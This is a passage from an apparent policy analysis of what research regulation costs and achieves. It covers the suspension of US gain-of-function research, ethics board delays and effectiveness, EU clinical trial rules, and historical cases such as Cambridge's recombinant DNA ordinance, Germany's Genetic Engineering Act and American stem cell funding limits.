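ASM and other scientific societies object that the suspended research was already closely scrutinized. That is fair, but the existing checks mainly covered whether a laboratory could do the work safely, while the order concerned whether some of it should be done at all.

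A halt can cost a project much more than a review. A review ends when somebody has judged the project, so an easy case can finish quickly, but a halt lasts until the government has finished writing its rules, however harmless the project is. In the earlier example of a $2 million project that loses 10 percent of its value for each year of delay, a three-month review cost $50,000. By December 2026, the suspension had lasted about 17 months, which would cost the same project about $283,000. The loss would be greater if the team broke up before the money returned. A doctoral student can't wait 17 months for an experiment, and a laboratory that has lost its grant may have to let its technicians go.

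While it lasts, a halt removes all the danger of the stopped experiments. That might easily be worth $283,000 for a project that could start a pandemic, but it almost certainly isn't for a study of why tuberculosis drugs fail.

### Why it is hard to stop only the dangerous experiments

Careless sorting only partly explains the tuberculosis suspensions. Scientists often learn what a gene does by disabling it, which is loss-of-function research. They may then restore the gene to check that it was responsible, which gives the organism back the ability it had lost. A related method disables a different gene in each of thousands of bacteria and exposes them all to an antibiotic. A few of the mutants may gain resistance and survive longer, but the researcher can't know which ones until the experiment is over.

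CSET researchers used machine learning, checked by experts, to identify about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 that involved gain or loss of function in pathogens. Gains and losses of function frequently appeared in the same study, and losses appeared in more papers. About 24 percent of the papers concerned vaccine development. CSET concludes that restrictions on gain-of-function research will also restrict the less risky loss-of-function work, because scientists use the same procedures for both.

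Regulators also could not solve the problem by controlling advanced tools. In 21 percent of the papers, researchers used serial passage, which means growing a pathogen through many generations in cells or animals so that it adapts. This method needs no gene editing, and scientists have used it to weaken viruses for vaccines as well as to make them spread better.

Good rules may still be possible, because the survey covered much more research than the public dispute does. CSET counted every kind of gain of function that met its search criteria, which could include a harmless microbe gaining the ability to use a new sugar. Nearly all the papers involved pathogens that scientists handle below the highest level of containment. A rule based partly on how much damage the result could do, like the July 2026 policy, can in principle leave most of this work unrestricted. But someone has to apply that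 test to each project, and nobody has been allowed to do so during the suspension.

### How to measure the 2026 policy

Researchers who want to know what the new policy does should start collecting data before it takes full effect. Berger and colleagues found some figures on the direct cost of the older rules but almost none on abandoned projects or lost staff, partly because nobody had recorded those losses at the time.

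Grant applications would show any effect of the rules years before published papers do, since work that a rule prevents in 2027 might not have appeared until 2030. NIH keeps the applications it rejects as well as those it funds, so it could count how many proposals on drug resistance or transmission it receives each year. A sharp fall would be the first direct evidence that the rules deter scientists from proposing such work. Interviews could then show whether those who stopped applying had changed subject, moved to a company or gone abroad.

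Such a study would also need a comparison group, which will be harder to find than it was for Dias and colleagues. The select agent rules applied to a list of agents that did not include *Klebsiella*. The July policy applies to any biological agent, so no federally funded American pathogen research is clearly outside it. British or Canadian scientists who work on the same organisms might serve as the comparison group if their funding follows a similar trend. Researchers could also compare fields that often produce the listed outcomes, such as antibiotic resistance, with fields that rarely do.

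The 2025 suspension may have accidentally created a better comparison. According to Treatment Action Group, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for potential suspension in his letter to the White House. If most of them kept their funding, they could serve as a comparison group that resembles the suspended projects far more closely than *Klebsiella* resembles anthrax. Comparing the two groups' staff, papers and later grants would give a reasonable estimate of how a halt affects research, after accounting for NIH's greater concern about the suspended projects.

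Berger and colleagues recommend measuring the burden of review by recording the time spent on every proposal a university checks, including the large majority that turn out to be exempt, because counting only the projects within a policy's scope misses most of the work. If a university screens 500 proposals for two hours each and sends three for national review, the screening takes 1,000 hours, which could easily exceed the time spent on the three.

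The benefits are harder to measure, but the policy's random audits could help. If the national body audited 400 projects that researchers had declared harmless and found that four should have gone to review, about 1 percent of such declarations would be wrong. The body could also publish what it changed in the projects it approved, and independent experts could compare the safety of the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. If they couldn't tell which plan was safer, the review would have achieved very little.

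## What do ethics boards and other compliance work cost, and do they protect people?

The select agent rules affect a few hundred laboratories, but almost every American academic with a federal grant has some compliance work. The typical grant holder spends more than 40 percent of research time on administrative and regulatory matters, according to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025). Most of that time has little to do with safety or ethics, although people often quote the figure as the cost of regulating science.

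The figure comes from surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to reduce paperwork. For one of these surveys, Schneider, Ness and colleagues wrote to about 53,000 leaders of federally funded projects in January 2012 and analysed about 13,500 replies (*2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, 2014). Respondents estimated how they had divided their time on those projects over an academic year.

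| Activity | Share of time on federal projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% | Running experiments, analysing data, publishing |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% | Making the case for a grant, preparing a budget |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% | Applying for approvals, developing protocols |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% | Buying equipment, managing staff, following safety rules |
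| Writing reports | 7.6% | Progress and final reports to the funder |

Proposals and reports make up 23 of the 42 percentage points. Scientists would still have to persuade a funder and account for the money if nobody reviewed their work for safety, and writing a proposal is partly planning the research. Applications to ethics and safety committees fall mainly within the 5.7 percent, although some of the later administration is also part of review.

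Comparing researchers who faced different rules gives another estimate of how much time review takes. About a quarter of respondents dealt only with finances, staff and reports on how they spent their paid hours, and they lost 40 percent of their time to requirements. Those with one further set of duties, such as rules on human subjects or on animals and laboratory safety, lost 43 percent, and those with two or more further sets lost 46 percent. For someone who spends 25 hours a week on federal projects, the difference of three to six percentage points is 45 to 90 minutes a week. Some of the extra rules concerned contracts or conflicts of interest. The groups did different kinds of research, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that review takes much less than 40 percent of researchers' time.

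The burden is also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Only 44 percent of respondents dealt with rules on human subjects and 25 percent with rules on animals. About 70 percent of the first group and almost 80 percent of the second said the rules took a substantial amount of time, a higher share than for any other duty, though Schneider and colleagues counted an answer of "some" as substantial.

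All these numbers are researchers' own estimates, and only 26 percent of those invited gave usable answers. People who resent paperwork were probably more likely to reply. Still, the results have been stable. The 2005 survey also found 42 percent, and *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) gives 44.3 percent for 2018. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, although the National Academies say regulation has kept growing.

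The same report gives some figures in dollars, but they don't measure safety review either. Large research institutions estimated they spent about $444,000 a year on disclosures meant to protect research from foreign interference, and nearly $1.4 million on NIH's data-sharing rules. The National Academies also say that careful oversight is necessary to protect volunteers and the public. They mainly object to duplicated and contradictory rules, and to universities that add their own requirements for fear of breaking the federal ones.

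### What an ethics board costs

Institutional review boards (IRBs) are the longest-running form of mandatory review in American research, so they should provide the best evidence of what review costs. Sugarman and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the typical academic medical centre spent about $740,000 a year on its boards, including the value of members' time. Though large for a committee, that sum is modest for a medical centre with hundreds of studies under way.

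Delay probably matters more. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two studies that went to 35 boards after the coordinating centres' own boards had approved them. Half the boards reached a final decision within 38.5 days, but the slowest took 139 days.

An ethics board's records can leave out most of the delay. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study of ways to improve health care at 14 sites. The boards took 14 days on average to approve the study, but local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations slowed the researchers. If so, about three quarters of the delay occurred before the boards received the application.

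*Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance* describes an institution where one ethics committee took a median of 53 days to approve large commercial drug trials, significantly longer than the other committees. The extra time almost certainly protected nobody, because the committee's members were reviewing science that the FDA had already reviewed, and nobody could alter the protocol. After the institution gave the slowest chairs more training and showed them their figures, the committee became as fast as the others.

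Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, looked at the evidence on whether review burdens research without adding protection. They found this likely only for studies at several sites, each with its own board.

### One study, many verdicts

The best-known example is a study that Green and colleagues described in 2006. They wanted to observe work at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, without testing a treatment. One site exempted the study from review, ten had one or two board members review it quickly, and 31 sent it to the full board. The last site refused permission because it considered the study too risky.

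Approval took a median of 286 days, and the slowest site took 798. The research team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly to change the wording of the consent form. Only about one in eight asked for a change to the study's procedures or substance.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* describes a project to observe heart operations at five hospitals and interview staff about safety hazards. One board exempted the project, while another required a full review and verbal consent from patients and staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* cites a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that 24 American boards sent to a full review and seven considered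 low-risk enough for a faster one. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost an estimated six to eight months to separate ethics reviews.

Boards can disagree for good reasons, since a study might be riskier in a hospital with sicker patients, but that can hardly explain why the same observational study was exempt at one clinic and too dangerous at another. At least one of those boards was wrong, so either the strict board needlessly deprived the public of useful research or the lenient one failed to protect patients. Either way, the disagreement weakens the case for leaving such decisions to dozens of local committees.

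The length of an ethics review is hard to predict. A researcher can plan for a three-month review, but not for one that may take anywhere from two months to two years.

### Has a single board saved time?

The obvious solution to duplicate reviews is to let one board decide for every site. In 2016, NIH issued a policy adopting this approach for the multi-site studies it funds, and since January 2020 a federal rule has required it for most federally funded research involving more than one American institution.

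The best evidence that central review saves time predates the rule. The National Cancer Institute had set up a central board that hospitals could choose to use for the institute's large trials. Wagner and colleagues reported in 2010 that hospitals using it got approval about a month sooner and spent about six fewer hours of staff time on each new study. But too few hospitals used the board, so it cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved. A central board has to pay its staff however many hospitals join, so it would have looked much better value with twice as many.

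These hospitals had volunteered, and may have been better organised than the rest. The institute's board also specialised in cancer trials, while the federal rule covers research ranging from surgery to surveys of schoolchildren. No comparable national study of the 2020 rule seems to exist. The rule must have eliminated many duplicate reviews, but each institution now has to sign an agreement with the outside board, and still has to check its own staff's training and conflicts of interest. That work could take as long as a second review for a study with two sites, though the rule should save much more time for a study with 43 sites.

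Using a single board also removes a safeguard, because when 43 boards review a study, one may notice a danger that another misses. A single board's mistake affects every site. Institutions now depend on boards whose quality they cannot assess, as the next findings show.

### Do the boards protect people?

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two agencies responsible for ethics boards, the FDA and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections, had never assessed how well the boards protect people. The agencies check whether boards follow the regulations, but a board can keep proper records and still approve a dangerous study.

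Inspections of ethics boards are rare. The Office for Human Research Protections inspected an average of seven boards a year between 2010 and 2021, less than 1 percent of those it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and restricted the activities of only eight boards over the same period. So few restrictions could mean that most boards are good, or that inspectors seldom check them.

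GAO's *Human Subjects Research*, an undercover investigation from 2009, gives some reason to doubt that ethics boards protect people. The investigators invented a medical device and sent a proposal to test it on people to three independent boards (those with no ties to a research institution). One approved it. The investigators also registered a fictitious board with the government. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often such failures happen. Independent boards reviewed 25 percent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, and some policymakers worry that these boards have a financial incentive to approve studies quickly.

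Christine Grady, a bioethicist at NIH, and a colleague reviewed 45 studies of institutional review boards (IRBs) from the previous few decades and found that none had tried to measure how effective the boards were, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*. The studies mostly measured things like days to approval and differences between boards. GAO, citing four systematic reviews, says nobody has a validated measure of how well a board protects volunteers.

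The agencies are partly to blame for this lack of evidence, since the health department's inspector general was already asking for better measures in 1998. In its latest updates, from 2024, GAO described some progress, including a joint working group on effectiveness, but still listed all four of its recommendations as open.

### Why prevented harm is hard to see

Even an agency that tried would find it difficult to measure how well ethics boards protect people. Suppose one in 1,000 unreviewed studies causes a serious, avoidable injury, and boards prevent half of these injuries. A researcher who compared 10,000 reviewed studies with 10,000 unreviewed ones would expect five injuries in the reviewed group and ten in the unreviewed group. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. The comparison would also be illegal for most of the research that matters, because the law requires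 review.

GAO points out that boards are only one of several protections. The company that pays for a trial, the hospital and the doctors running it all have reasons to keep volunteers safe, so a low injury rate doesn't show that the board prevented injuries. Boards may also prevent harm without asking for any changes. A researcher who knows that a board will read the consent form is likely to write a more honest one, and the board's records will show only an easy approval. This benefit is as hard to observe as the loss of good projects that researchers never propose.

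Boards are also supposed to prevent wrongs that cause no physical injury, such as experimenting on people without telling them. A count of injuries would not include these wrongs.

When federal officials revised the rules for human-subjects research, they considered having researchers report medical problems among their volunteers to a central database. This would have given a partial measure of the boards' performance by allowing comparisons between them. Officials dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the comparisons would be valid, since a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires. It would be easier to send many boards the same invented proposal with a known flaw and count how many notice it. GAO lists this as an option, though it would test the boards' judgment and not the safety of actual volunteers.

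### The case from history

The strongest argument for ethics boards is how researchers treated people before the boards were required. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, with hundreds of African American men. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the researchers did not offer it to the men who had the disease. The study continued until a journalist exposed it in 1972. Congress responded with a 1974 law requiring review boards at institutions that wanted federal health money for research on people.

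Nothing on that scale appears to have happened in federally funded American research since. This is some evidence that the boards protect people, but attitudes to race and to patients' rights changed over the same period, and doctors became much more exposed to lawsuits. It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement the boards caused.

Tuskegee also shows that the kind of review matters. In 1969 a government panel made up mostly of doctors reviewed the study and let it continue. Later rules required informed consent and at least one outsider on every board, which addressed the panel's failure more directly than another meeting of experts would have.

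Boards have missed dangers too. In 2001 a healthy 24-year-old, Ellen Roche, died after she inhaled a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The university's board had approved the study, and neither it nor the researchers had found reports from the 1950s that linked the chemical to lung damage. The government then suspended almost all the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

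Strict review can also harm patients. Another Johns Hopkins team helped intensive care units in Michigan adopt a short checklist for inserting catheters, with steps as simple as washing hands. The checklist posed almost no risk to patients, and infections, which can kill, fell by up to two thirds. The university's board had exempted the project, but in 2007 the Office for Human Research Protections decided that it should have had a proper review. The team suspended its data collection until the office relented a few months later.

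Independent review and consent seem worth their cost for research that puts volunteers in real danger. For interviews, observation and small improvements to care, there is fairly good evidence of cost but hardly any of benefit.

### Europe's clinical trials

American ethics boards have existed for so long that it is hard to compare research with and without them. The European Union changed its rules for drug trials more recently, through the Clinical Trials Directive of 2001, which countries had to apply from May 2004. The Directive required every trial of a medicine to get permission from the national regulator and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. It was meant to protect volunteers and make national rules more alike. But each country wrote it into law differently, so a trial in ten countries needed ten sets of permissions, often with different forms and questions.

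The Directive's requirements also varied little with a trial's risk. A university comparing two drugs that doctors had prescribed for decades had to meet much the same requirements as a company testing a new molecule. British cancer researchers reported that the cost of running non-commercial trials roughly doubled.

When the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive in 2012, it said that applications for trials had fallen by 25 percent, from more than 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,800 in 2011. It also reported that companies needed about twice as many staff as before to handle applications, and that the average delay before a trial could start had risen by 90 percent to 152 days.

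The increase in cost and delay is easier to attribute to the Directive than the fall in applications is. Applications began to fall three years after the new rules took effect, and the 2008 financial crisis happened during the decline. Drug companies were also moving trials to Asia and Latin America, where they could recruit patients more cheaply. The EU's shared database of trials began only in 2004, so there is no good count from before the Directive to compare with later years. In Denmark, where records go back further, Berendt and colleagues found no clear drop in academic drug trials after the change. The Commission accepted that the Directive was not the only cause of the fall in applications.

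If the Directive was the main cause, a better law should have brought trials back. The replacement, adopted in 2014, lets a sponsor submit one application through a single website for all the countries involved. The countries assess most of the scientific questions together, and trials that add little risk beyond that of normal treatment have lighter requirements. Ethics committees still take part, but they must meet the common deadlines.

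The new law did not apply until January 2022 because the website took years to build, and sponsors could choose the old system for new trials for another year. Many sponsors then complained that the website was slow and unreliable. Meanwhile, Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 percent in 2013 to 12 percent in 2023, according to an analysis for the European drug industry's trade association. The number of trials worldwide rose by 38 percent over the same period, so by these figures Europe had about a quarter fewer trials in 2023 than in 2013.

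Most of that decline happened under the old Directive, which fits the view that bad rules drove trials away. But the decline also coincided with rapid growth in China's drug industry, which would have reduced Europe's share under any rules. The trade association also has an interest in faster approval. The figures end too early to judge the new law, because sponsors didn't have to use it for all new trials until January 2023 and had until January 2025 to transfer their old ones.

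The Commission evidently thinks approval is still too slow, since in December 2025 it proposed a Biotech Act that would shorten the deadlines again. That may help, but companies also choose a country for its hospitals, its costs and how quickly patients enrol. Once another country has built up those advantages, cutting a few weeks from the review may not bring the trials back.

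## Have rules on new biology driven research away or helped it grow?

Europe had an established drug trial business when it tightened its rules. In a new field, governments can set rules before there is any industry to drive away, and the places where the first companies build their laboratories may stay important for decades. Governments have had to decide on such rules for genetic engineering and for research on human embryos, and the results have varied widely.

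### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the resulting recombinant DNA in bacteria. Some of the method's inventors were worried about it. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* lists these as experiments that would give bacteria a type of resistance they did not already have, and experiments that would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. No law backed the moratorium, but scientists seem to have respected it. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk.

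NIH turned this agreement into its Guidelines in June 1976. The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and required specially weakened microbes for some experiments. They were a condition of funding, so companies without federal money could ignore them. NIH began to relax them in the late 1970s, after years of experiments had caused no known harm, and had exempted most routine work by the early 1980s. The first drug made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, won American approval in 1982.

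A seven-month pause and a few years of strict rules evidently didn't end the field. The rules may even have prevented worse legislation, which Congress was considering at the time but never passed. But recombinant DNA was so useful that it would probably have survived much clumsier regulation. The Supreme Court also helped the industry in 1980 by allowing patents on engineered organisms.

### The city that made the rules binding

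Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further than NIH. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with the university for years, took up residents' fears that an engineered organism might escape. The city council halted at least the riskier experiments for three months and then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, for four more, while a board of local people, including clerical workers and physicians, studied the danger.

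In February 1977 the council let the work resume under an ordinance that made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, added some safety requirements, banned P4 work and created a committee to supervise the laboratories. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call this the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country, while Time's *Doomsday* described its standards as only slightly stricter than NIH's. Both descriptions could be right, because hardly any other American city had binding rules.

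The rules disrupted some scientists' work. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or in New York until their own laboratory was ready. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delay, took his group's attempt to clone the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, where stray rat DNA spoiled the experiment. The California company Genentech succeeded first, using a gene made from chemicals, which the Guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

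The industry came to Cambridge anyway. By 2008 the city had 155 biotechnology firms (Debel and Howland, 2008, *Lab Plans Raise Safety Concerns*). Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of them in the world. Feldman and Lowe argue that the ordinance unexpectedly made the city friendly to business and anchored the industry there.

Scheffler found some support for this in company records. When Biogen, which Gilbert had co-founded, looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned that Cambridge's biosafety committee would limit the company's work. But officials in nearby Malden were also uneasy about it, and Biogen's finance chief noted that Cambridge had already been through its dispute, while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. Gilbert gave the same reason decades later in The Harvard Crimson's *Biotech Hub Expands*, saying that Cambridge "already has a discipline about how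 to handle recombinant DNA".

Uncertainty about local rules hindered a rival, the Genetics Institute. It first chose a building in Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the aldermen refused a permit and considered a complete ban, and the company gave up on the site. It then tried Boston, which had no rules either, and hundreds of people turned out to question the plan. Boston passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's, and the company opened a laboratory there, but it moved to Cambridge in 1982.

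Lenders also liked settled rules. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to other uses, so a bank risked being left with a useless building if protesters blocked the tenant. Banks and landlords therefore asked the city's committee for proof that a company had passed its review. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to renewing its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a site that the city could then close. The council agreed to inspect the laboratory annually instead.

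The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) also changes with the science, because amendments to the NIH Guidelines take effect in the city unless the health commissioner acts within 60 days. If NIH abolishes the Guidelines, the last version stays in force there. NIH has proposed replacing the Guidelines, so laboratories in Cambridge could end up following both the old rules and the new ones.

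### Did the ordinance build the cluster?

Biogen's papers suggest that the universities mattered more than the ordinance. Its American advisers said that being close to Harvard or MIT was essential, which more or less required a site in Cambridge. The ordinance probably helped Cambridge beat Somerville and Malden, but it is much less likely to have helped Boston beat Chicago. It was not in force when Biogen applied, because the city had accidentally repealed it in 1978. Biogen worked with officials to write the replacement, which the council passed in 1981. The company was attracted to Cambridge more because the city had settled its debate than because of any particular requirement.

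California is also a problem for the theory. Genentech settled in South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and Cetus, another early firm, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, which borders Berkeley, for the same reason. The Bay Area built a biotechnology industry as famous as Boston's, so strict local rules were clearly not necessary for growth.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Cambridge and Berkeley. *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage* (Lowe and Feldman, 2008) reports that Berkeley adopted an ordinance identical to Cambridge's, yet scientists and entrepreneurs came to see the two ordinances in opposite ways. Lowe and Feldman attribute the difference to how the cities involved and educated their citizens. They may be right, but the neighbouring towns also differed. A company that disliked Berkeley's rules could move a mile or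 two to a more relaxed town, while companies near Harvard found those nearby more hostile than Cambridge.

### Germany's Genetic Engineering Act

Germany is the usual example of rules driving a new industry away. Silvia (1999) gives the standard account in the foreword to *Reversal of Fortune*. The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 stunted German biotechnology, several chemical companies moved their research abroad, and thousands of entrepreneurs left. In this account, the industry boomed after the government loosened the law in 1993.

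The Act replaced voluntary guidelines with a requirement that anyone working with genetically modified organisms, in a university or a company, notify the authorities or get their consent. Horst Domdey, a Munich biochemist who co-founded two biotechnology companies, complains in Silvia's book that the law added a great deal of paperwork for scientists without changing safety levels. He says that after the revision, a new company could get all its permits from one office in less than a month, and that one recent case had taken three days.

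The German chemical company Hoechst faced its worst uncertainty before Germany had a law on genetic engineering. In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse stopped the company from operating a plant that would make human insulin with engineered bacteria, because no German law expressly permitted such plants. The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 supplied the missing legal basis.

The figures also fit poorly with the claim that the Act drove research away. Gill (1995), in *Splicing genes, splitting society*, gives the number of German laboratories doing small-scale genetic engineering as 704 in 1987, 1,254 in 1990 and 1,929 in 1993. The Act was at its strictest between 1990 and 1993. Some of the growth is not real, because the 1993 figure adds new applications without subtracting laboratories that had closed, and a compulsory register will pick up some that a voluntary one missed. Still,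 the figures show no sign that basic research collapsed. The number of large-scale facilities barely changed, at 60, 53 and 58, but it had stopped growing before the Act.

Outdoor trials of engineered plants are better evidence for the critics. Germany approved one in 1993, six in 1994 and more than 20 in 1995, after the revision had abolished public hearings for them. Gill, however, attributes the increase to a large company, AgrEvo, entering the field. Gill also argues that German firms held back because they feared boycotts, and that many plant breeders saw little need for genetic engineering, neither of which a gentler law would have changed.

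In another chapter of Silvia's book, Arthur Daemmrich found that most of the growth in German investment in the United States came after 1992, as Germany was relaxing its strict law. If companies had been fleeing regulation, their investment should have surged under the strict law and slowed afterward. This is only a rough test, since the data cover all foreign investment and a company might buy an American firm for its customers.

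The main rival explanation for the boom is that funding became easier to get. Start-ups multiplied from about 1997, more than three years after the revision. By then, a company that raised one million marks from investors could borrow two million more from public development banks, which also bore about half of the investors' loss if the company failed. A federal competition called BioRegio had pushed regions to promote the industry, and a new stock exchange admitted young companies that had never made a profit. In Munich, Domdey had known only two venture capital firms in the mid-1990s, each making one biotechnology deal a year. By 1998 there were sixteen, seven of which invested in biotechnology.

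The 1990 Act probably kept some commercial projects out of Germany. Domdey says American firms chose other European countries because of it, and a country can keep a reputation for obstruction after it changes the law that caused it. But the law's revision and the subsidies came so close together that nobody can credit the boom to deregulation alone.

### American limits on stem cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. He objected on ethical grounds, because scientists destroy an embryo to obtain the cells. The policy did not require safety reviews of projects, but it is a useful case because economists have measured its effects much more carefully than those of the Cambridge or German rules.

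Federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing), but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could use private or state money as they liked, but a laboratory that did both kinds of work had to keep them physically separate.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, to measure how much research built on each discovery. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both of these exciting fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cell research.

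The method, called difference-in-differences, resembles the earlier comparison of anthrax with *Klebsiella*. Suppose that before the policy, American groups published 100 follow-up papers for every 100 foreign ones in both stem cells and RNA interference. If the American figure then fell to 41 for stem cells but stayed at 100 for RNA interference, the policy's estimated effect would be a 59 percent drop. A general shift of science towards Asia would affect both fields and so cancel out.

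Furman and colleagues found that American output was about 59 percent below the expected level in 2002 and 2003. The gap narrowed to an average of 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 25 leading American research universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 but then caught up almost completely, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for instance, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but was unaffected after that. Scientists with private donors or foreign collaborators could get around the restriction, while others had to wait or work on something else.

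American output was already down by 51 percent in 2001, although Bush didn't announce the policy until August and a project usually takes at least six months to reach print. Furman and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty began with the 2000 election, after which the new administration froze the grant applications NIH had invited. If so, uncertainty about the policy did nearly as much damage as the policy itself. But the early drop could also mean that output in the two fields was diverging for some other reason, in which case the later estimates are too high.

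Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, followed the field until 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. This doesn't contradict the earlier study as much as it seems to. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years, so a bad start hardly affects the total of 1,847. Vakili and colleagues also compared countries with permissive and restrictive policies, and these are some of the shares of world publications they report.

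| Authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cell research | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Israel | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| All permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The restrictive countries, which mostly limited the research itself, had less than half the share one would expect from their work in the other two fields. The United States limited only one source of funding and kept its share, but the research moved within the country. Output rose quickly in states such as California and Massachusetts that began funding it in 2005 and 2006, and declined after 2007 in states that never did. American scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often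 as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

The policy did reduce the research it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite an analysis by Moon and Cho, who found that Americans did relatively less research on creating new cell lines while scientists in permissive countries did more. Moving the work abroad was not much of a success for people who believed that destroying embryos was wrong.

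### Britain's embryo licences

Britain required a licence for every embryo research project, whoever paid for it. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born there in 1978. In 1984 a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research entirely passed a vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time.

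The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 adopted Warnock's limit and created an authority to license research on human embryos. Doing such research without a licence is a crime. An applicant must show that the project serves a purpose listed in the law and needs human embryos. A licence lasts for up to three years, and inspectors visit the laboratory. A reviewer of dangerous pathogen research might use a similar test of necessity.

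The purposes for which British law allows embryo research originally included the study of infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. In 2001 Parliament added research into serious disease more generally, which allowed stem cell work. Two years later, a team at King's College London announced the country's first human embryonic stem cell line. In 2016 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority allowed scientists at the Francis Crick Institute to edit the genes of human embryos, an experiment that many countries would not have permitted.

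Britain produced 8 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, against 6 percent of papers in the comparison fields, which shows that a field can be healthy under licensing but is weak evidence that licensing helped. Israel and Singapore exceeded their shares in other fields by much more, and British embryologists were among the best in the world before the Act. The stronger argument for licensing is political. After the 1985 vote, the realistic alternative was probably a ban, and licensing gave worried politicians a reason to let the research continue.

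### Medical devices

The best measurements of how approval affects innovation come from medical devices. They concern permission to sell a product, so they apply to research only by analogy.

The economist Ariel Stern reported in 2017 that the FDA took about seven months, or 34 percent, longer to approve the first high-risk device of its kind than to approve later ones. Stern estimated that the delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new device to market. Small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind, perhaps because they had the least money to cover a delay. The technical novelty of a device explained little of the delay, but approval became considerably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type of device. If these findings are right, the FDA could have avoided much of the delay, without lowering its standards, by telling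 companies earlier what evidence it required.

Another economist, Parker Rogers, compared types of device that the FDA had moved into a less strictly regulated category with types it had left alone. After the change, companies invented more devices, the inventions were of higher quality, and more firms entered the market. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell. Rogers suggests that lighter regulation exposed companies to more lawsuits, which made them more careful.

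This is good evidence that the FDA had been regulating those devices too heavily. But the agency presumably chose devices it already considered fairly safe, so relaxing its rules for all devices might not have the same result. The threat of lawsuits would also do much less to prevent a pandemic, since no laboratory could pay for the damage.

### What the helpful rules had in common

In Cambridge and Britain, a scientist could find out how to get permission and then rely on it. Somerville and Hesse had fewer written rules but were worse places to build a laboratory, because nobody could say what would satisfy the objectors. But clarity isn't enough. The American stem cell policy was fairly clear after August 2001, yet no precaution could make a new cell line eligible for federal money. A demanding review that careful applicants can pass may do less harm than a simple rule with no way to qualify.

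The better rules also changed as people learned more. NIH relaxed its Guidelines within a few years, and Cambridge accepted the changes. Germany revised its Act after three years, while the stem cell restriction lasted until 2009.

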